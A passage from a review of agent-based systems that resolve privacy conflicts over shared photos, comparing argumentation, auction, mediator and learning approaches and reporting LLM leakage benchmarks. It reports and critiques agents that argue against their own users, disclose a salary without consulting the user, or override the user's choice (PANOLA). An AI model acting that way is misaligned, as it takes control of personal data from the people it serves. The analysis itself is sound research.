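Arguing also reveals a good deal about users. By the end of Scenario 2, Alice's agent has received Bob's rule about festivals and the reasoning behind it, even though the photo stays offline. Kökciyan and colleagues compare PriArg with PriNego, FaceBlock and CoPE, a Facebook application in which co-owners vote on a photo's settings, and accept that PriArg fails on concealment. PriArg alone satisfies two of their four criteria, persuasion and consulting outsiders. They leave out fairness, one of PriNego's original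 aims. PACCART, a later system by Di Scala and Yolum (2023), gives users some control over what their agents reveal.

### Arguments about social context

A rule such as "no festival photos" applies regardless of who is asking or why. In *Contextual Integrity for Argumentation-based Privacy Reasoning*, Ogunniye and Kökciyan (2023) try to account for both using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information flows properly when it follows the norms of its social setting. For example, a patient expects a doctor to keep medical details confidential, but in an emergency the doctor may pass them to other medical staff without explicit consent. The agents' ontology records people's roles and the contexts they share, such as friendship, work or an emergency. It also separates the user's preferences from what the norms of a context allow. When the two conflict, the agents start a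 dialogue.

In one example, Alice asks for Bob's location after a gas explosion near his home. She is his colleague, his Facebook friend and the emergency responder at work. Bob's agent recommends sharing the location, but Bob objects because he does not share it with friends. The agent replies that the explosion has put him and Alice in an emergency context. Because Bob has no answer, Alice gets the location. The agent here argues against its own user, whereas in PriArg an agent argues only on its user's behalf.

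Ogunniye and Kökciyan use ASPIC+, so agents can contest the conclusions of privacy rules, which PriArg does not allow. Agents still cannot contest the rules for identifying a context. Ogunniye and Kökciyan do not use preferences, although ASPIC+ can handle them, and an attack succeeds unless other arguments defend its target. The result in Bob's case also depends on the simplification that different contexts are contraries, so an emergency rules out friendship. But Alice can be Bob's friend during an emergency, and elsewhere in their paper, people can be in several contexts at once.

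Their other example also depends heavily on trust. Charlie, an administrator, can see Bob's salary, and his agent wants to pass it to Alice, the health and safety manager. Bob's agent refuses. Charlie's agent explains that Bob has had an accident and that Alice needs the figure to work out compensation. Bob's agent did not know about the accident, but it accepts the explanation and allows the disclosure without checking with Bob. Ogunniye and Kökciyan note that input from malicious or incompetent agents should carry less weight, but their system cannot do this. They support the system with worked examples and proof sketches, and did not test it with users.

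## How well the agents represent people and their values

Alice's agent should look after her interests but also treat the other people in her photo decently. In *Daring to Trust AI*, an inaugural lecture at Utrecht, Yolum (2024) lists five phrases that a trustworthy AI system should be able to say. "I don't know" concerns competence, and "Here is why" concerns explanation. "I got this" means acting on its own judgement of what a situation calls for. "With all due respect" means refusing an instruction that would harm the user or someone else, and "Fair enough" means accepting that another person has a point.

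Yolum applies "Fair enough" to group photos. When co-owners want different things, an agent should understand why the others disagree and "go with their decision". If every agent did this, Alice's agent would adopt Bob's wishes while Bob's agent adopted hers, so the agents would still need a way to decide who gives way.

In the programs, a fixed rule decides when an agent gives way. The uploader's agent in PriNego accepts every objection, an agent in PriArg gives way only when it has no reply, and an agent with utilities or points gives way if its own user's utility or points allow it. None of these agents considers how much the outcome matters to the other person. Bob may not mind this as long as Errol doesn't see the party picture, but such an agent will treat another user's mild dislike the same as a fear of losing a job.

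In the 2025 keynote, Yolum said that agents need empathy, self-reflection and social awareness, and called for ways to represent and measure these skills. The tests of PriNego and PriArg did not measure them.

### Losing an argument to keep a secret

Di Scala and Yolum (2023), in *PACCART*, tackle a weakness of PriArg, which is that arguing reveals so much about the user. A PACCART agent argues in much the same way but has three settings that limit what it discloses:

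- Scope is how much the agent says in one turn, from a single short argument to every useful argument it has.
- Division is how finely the agent sorts its rules and facts into levels, starting with those its user minds revealing least.
- Dedication is the chance that the agent opens the next level when it has used up the current one. If it does not, it concedes the dispute.

Suppose Bob's agent has four arguments, one on each level, and a dedication of 75%. It starts on the first level and has to pass three random draws to reach the fourth, so its chance of getting there is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. If it instead spreads the ten rules and facts behind those arguments over ten levels, it has to pass nine draws to reach the last one, and the chance falls to 7.5%.

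Bob's agent can therefore lose while holding a winning argument. This is deliberate, because it keeps the unused argument secret. But the draws don't depend on what is in the photo, so Bob's agent could fight to the end over a dull picture and give up at once on an embarrassing one. Di Scala and Yolum suggest that later versions could give some disputes more weight than others.

In the first test, agents with 80 different combinations of settings competed against one another on 200 computer-generated disputes. Agents that used their shortest argument first won more and revealed less. Agents set to finer division or lower dedication also revealed less, but they won less.

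### Equal treatment for different kinds of user

Di Scala and Yolum also want the agent to serve different people equally well, which they call equity. They use five types of user from earlier research, defined by their knowledge about privacy and their motivation to protect it. "Fundamentalists", about 3% of people, are high on both, and the "Marginally Concerned", about 23%, are low on both. An agent divides its content more finely if its user knows more, and has lower dedication if its user is more motivated.

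In a second simulation, each type of agent faced 100 opponents, mixed in the proportions found among real people. Di Scala and Yolum averaged each agent's win rate with the share of its content it kept hidden. All five personalised agents scored between 0.6 and 0.7. An "indifferent" agent, which reveals every useful argument at once, kept 66% of its content hidden but won only 18.5% of the time. Di Scala and Yolum conclude that no user is at a disadvantage.

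The Fundamentalists' agent won least and concealed most, while the agent of the Marginally Concerned won most and concealed least, a pattern the average hides. With the ten rules and facts from Bob's example, a Fundamentalist's agent would be willing to use the last one in only about one in 260,000 disputes, while an agent for someone Marginally Concerned would be willing to in three out of four. If a Fundamentalist objects to a photo and her agent gives up, her reasons stay private and the photo goes online. Many people who care strongly about privacy would rather reveal their reasons and keep the photo offline. The averages show equal treatment only if every user values hiding a rule as much as winning a dispute.

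The comparison with the indifferent agent also does not show that personalisation helps. All five personalised agents put forward their shortest argument first, which had generally helped in the earlier simulation. An agent that did this without personalisation might have done as well, but the second simulation did not include one.

Di Scala and Yolum then asked 105 people how much they would trust such an agent, on a scale from 1 (strongly distrust) to 5 (strongly trust). The basic agent, without the additions, averaged 2.86, and the full one averaged 3.47. The participants rated written descriptions and had not used either agent. When they rated the basic agent again at the end, its average fell to 2.36. Its description had not changed, but by then they had read about what it lacked. This may also explain part of the gap between the two agents.

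Trust rose significantly in every group except the Fundamentalists (P = .18). Di Scala and Yolum attribute this to the group having only eight members. That could explain the lack of significance, but the group's highest average trust rating was only 2.13, close to "distrust". In follow-up interviews, one Fundamentalist said that trust would depend heavily on who made the agent. Another participant liked the idea of personalisation but doubted they could tell whether the agent had got it right.

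### Bidding for privacy

In *PANO*, Ulusoy and Yolum (2018) replace argument with an auction. The agents bid an invented currency on what to do with a photo, and the option with the highest total wins. If Alice's agent bids 8 to keep a photo private, while Bob's and Carol's agents bid 3 and 2 to share it, the photo stays private. Because Alice's bid changed the result, she pays a tax. Under the standard version, devised by Edward Clarke, she pays 5, the combined loss to Bob and Carol as measured by their bids. The amount depends on their bids, not hers, so her agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

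A bid shows how strongly someone feels but not why, so auctions keep people's reasons private. They give more weight to people who feel strongly, but also to people with currency to spend. Ulusoy and Yolum (2021) explain that users of an earlier auction system earned currency by publishing content and tagging the people in it, which favours those who post a lot. PANO limits the advantage of rich users by capping bids and by letting them spend currency earned with one group of co-owners only in later auctions with the same group.

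The maximum bid also limits a person with a great deal at stake. If it is 10, four friends who each bid 3 to share a photo outbid one person who wants to keep it private, no matter how strongly that person feels. Ulusoy and Yolum also suggest that agents bid low when they are short of currency. Someone who has just spent currency to block several photos would then have less say over the next one, however bad it was.

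In *Agents for Preserving Privacy* (2020), Ulusoy and Yolum had agents adjust their bids after seeing how earlier auctions turned out. In simulations, these agents protected privacy better than agents that did not learn. In *PANOLA* (2022), Ulusoy and Yolum present a personal assistant that also learns to bid.

Yolum's lecture uses PANOLA to illustrate "With all due respect". The assistant can check whether other users make similar choices and, if they don't, override its own user. This could protect someone who has never given privacy much thought. But a campaigner might want strangers to see a protest photo that most people would show only to friends, and an agent that overrode her would be representing the majority's preferences rather than hers.

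### A mediator that estimates who will give way

Such and Criado use a single mediator. It reads every co-owner's sharing policy, finds the viewers they disagree about, and estimates how willing each co-owner would be to give way:

*willingness = ½ × [(5 − importance) ÷ (5 + importance) + (5 − sensitivity) ÷ (5 + sensitivity)]*

The mediator scores closeness between people from 0 to 5. Each of a user's groups of friends has a cut-off, the lowest closeness at which the user still lets friends in that group see the photo. Sensitivity is the average of these cut-offs. Importance is the gap between the cut-off for a viewer's group and the user's closeness to that viewer.

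In Such and Criado's example, Alice's cut-off for closeness is 2. Bob also wants to include Eve, whose closeness to Alice is 1, and Frank, whose closeness to her is 0. Alice's willingness to give way is 0.55 for Eve and 0.43 for Frank, and the mediator counts anything above 0.5 as high. Bob is unwilling to leave out Eve, his best friend, but doesn't much mind leaving out Frank. The mediator therefore proposes showing the photo to Eve but not to Frank. If both co-owners were unwilling to give way, the one who wanted to exclude the viewer would prevail. If both were willing, the majority would decide, with an extra vote for the uploader in a tie.

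Fifty people each imagined themselves in ten photos and said whether they would give way. The mediator predicted their answers correctly more often than three simpler rules did: letting the uploader decide, taking a majority vote and giving everyone a veto. This is useful evidence that people's readiness to give way varies with the situation.

The formula can badly misjudge a user's objection to sharing something with a person they barely know. In one of PriNego's test scenarios, Alice wanted to keep a beach picture from David, who had just given her a job. Suppose she is happy for all her other friends to see it, including some with a closeness of 1, and David also scores 1. Importance is then 0 and sensitivity is 1, so her willingness is 0.83. The mediator would predict that she would give way, and David would see the picture whether or not Bob, the uploader, felt strongly about it. Alice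 could reject the proposal and talk to Bob herself, but Such and Criado also suggest letting users accept all proposals automatically.

Other users need to see only the proposed solution, but the mediator sees everyone's policies and closeness scores. Such and Criado suggest building the mediator into the social network's privacy controls, which would put the network in charge of it.

### Values as part of the calculation

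Mosca and Such's agent ELVIRA, presented in *An explainable assistant for multiuser privacy* (2022), considers moral values as well as utility. Each user ranks four values: making others happy, getting one's own way, being cautious, and being open to compromises that nobody proposed at first. From highest to lowest rank, the values count for 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. An option gains the points for each value it promotes and loses them for each value it goes against. The agent then multiplies the total by the option's utility for its user.

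Suppose Alice ranks others' happiness first, then caution, openness and getting her own way, so that these values have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Bob's narrower audience promotes the first two values and goes against the other two, so it scores 4 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 4. Her own preferred audience promotes getting her own way but goes against others' happiness and openness, so it scores 1 − 4 − 2 = −5. Her agent therefore favours Bob's audience, as long as both audiences have some positive utility for her. If she had swapped her first and last values, Bob's audience would have scored −2 and hers 1.

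This is closer to "Fair enough" than anything in PriNego or PriArg, because the agent represents Alice's concern for other people as one of her wishes. But the uploader's agent adds up everyone's scores and picks the option with the highest total, so if Alice is considerate and Bob is not, both agents push for what Bob wants. Alice would repeatedly lose to Bob, even if her ranking accurately reflects her values.

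Mosca and Such found in simulations and two user studies that ELVIRA balanced utility and values better than earlier approaches, and that users were more satisfied with its recommendations. Di Scala and Yolum point out that ELVIRA cannot conceal preferences, because it assumes all agents share the same knowledge.

### Where the preferences come from

All these methods need to know what the user wants. PriNego and PriArg rely on rules that people have trouble writing. In the lecture, Yolum adds that people often express strong concerns about privacy but disclose more than those concerns would suggest. An agent could instead learn from what people share, but this may not show what they want either, since a person who shares too much may simply be careless.

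*Uncertainty-aware Personal Assistant for Making Personalized Privacy Decisions* (Aycı, Sensoy and colleagues, 2022) describes PURE, an assistant that learns to label images as private or public. Yolum uses it as an example of an assistant that can answer "I don't know". For each image, a neural network produces an amount of evidence for each label. PURE's uncertainty is 2 ÷ (2 + total evidence), so it is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when the evidence totals 18. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold the user has set, PURE leaves the decision to the user.

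On 5,000 test images, PURE was right 89% of the time when it had to label all of them. When it left the quarter it was least certain about to the user, it was right on 95% of the rest. At these rates, the user would have to look at 1,250 images to prevent about 360 mistakes, and PURE would have labelled the other 890 or so correctly.

Users can also make PURE more cautious. When Aycı and colleagues set the penalty for calling a private image public at ten times the penalty for the reverse, PURE correctly classified 91% of private images, up from 86%, and 89% of public ones, down from 92%. For the three people who had labelled the most images, training PURE on their own labels cut the share of images it was uncertain about from 30–34% to 19–22%. Labels from other people made much less difference.

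PURE's predictions count as right when they match labels from people who had neither taken the images nor chosen to share them. PURE also ignores who will see an image and assumes that it belongs to one user. Handing decisions back to users would be more disruptive with group photos. If three co-owners' assistants each independently handed back a quarter of the photos, 58% of them would need a decision from at least one co-owner. The real figure would probably be lower, since the assistants would tend to be uncertain about the same photos.

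Newer assistants also ask their users when they are unsure. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) presents ARIEL, a language-model agent that follows its user's earlier decisions and asks the user when those decisions do not settle a new case.

Potential users may want to be asked more often than that. Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025), in *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, held focus groups with 11 experts and 26 potential users, recruited through a Dutch law faculty. The groups discussed an imaginary assistant for matters such as website consent, not group photos. Participants mostly wanted it to rely on preferences people had stated, and they disagreed about letting it learn from behaviour. The users wanted to approve every decision and be able to override the assistant. This conflicts with PriNego's aim of automation and with an assistant that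 overrides its user. Participants also strongly distrusted big technology companies as providers, which counts against a mediator run by the social network.

The experts raised the concern that if every assistant faithfully pursues its own user's preferences, the group as a whole may end up worse off. Knowing each user better would not solve this problem.

### Language models and several people's secrets

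Language models can take instructions in ordinary words, so they might spare users from writing formal rules. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight models keep several people's information apart. The test has 265 workplace tasks, such as assigning work or planning a patient's discharge from hospital. To schedule a meeting, for example, an agent may need to know that an employee is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. A run failed if the agents used or passed on an unnecessary detail like this, let the wrong person see something, or missed a fact they needed.

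One of the set-ups resembles Yolum's, with an agent for each user and no coordinator. Although they were told to put privacy first, the models failed in 79.6% to 100% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did best, and Claude Fable 5.1 failed in 87%. This measure is strict, since a single slip fails a run. Fable 5.1 shared about 11% of the details it should have held back, counting any it leaked in at least one of three attempts.

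Separate agents protected people better than a single agent that could see everything. Averaged across the models, they shared 19% of the inappropriate details, while the single agent shared 37%. However, the separate agents gathered fewer of the facts they needed.

As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never shared personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it shared 36% of the private details attached to useful facts. The same problem arises in objecting to a photo, where Bob's agent has to get Errol removed from the audience without explaining what Bob is hiding from him. Programs that filtered the single agent's output cut violations to about 6%, but the best of them also reduced the share of necessary facts that got through from 97% to 78%.

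Disputes over photos are harder in one respect than the tasks Gupta and colleagues designed, in which users had no conflicting goals and agents could complete every task without a leak. They describe another test, MAGPIE (Juneja and colleagues, 2025), that comes closer to a multi-party privacy conflict. Its 200 negotiations each involve three to seven users, and the agents cannot complete the task if they withhold all private information.
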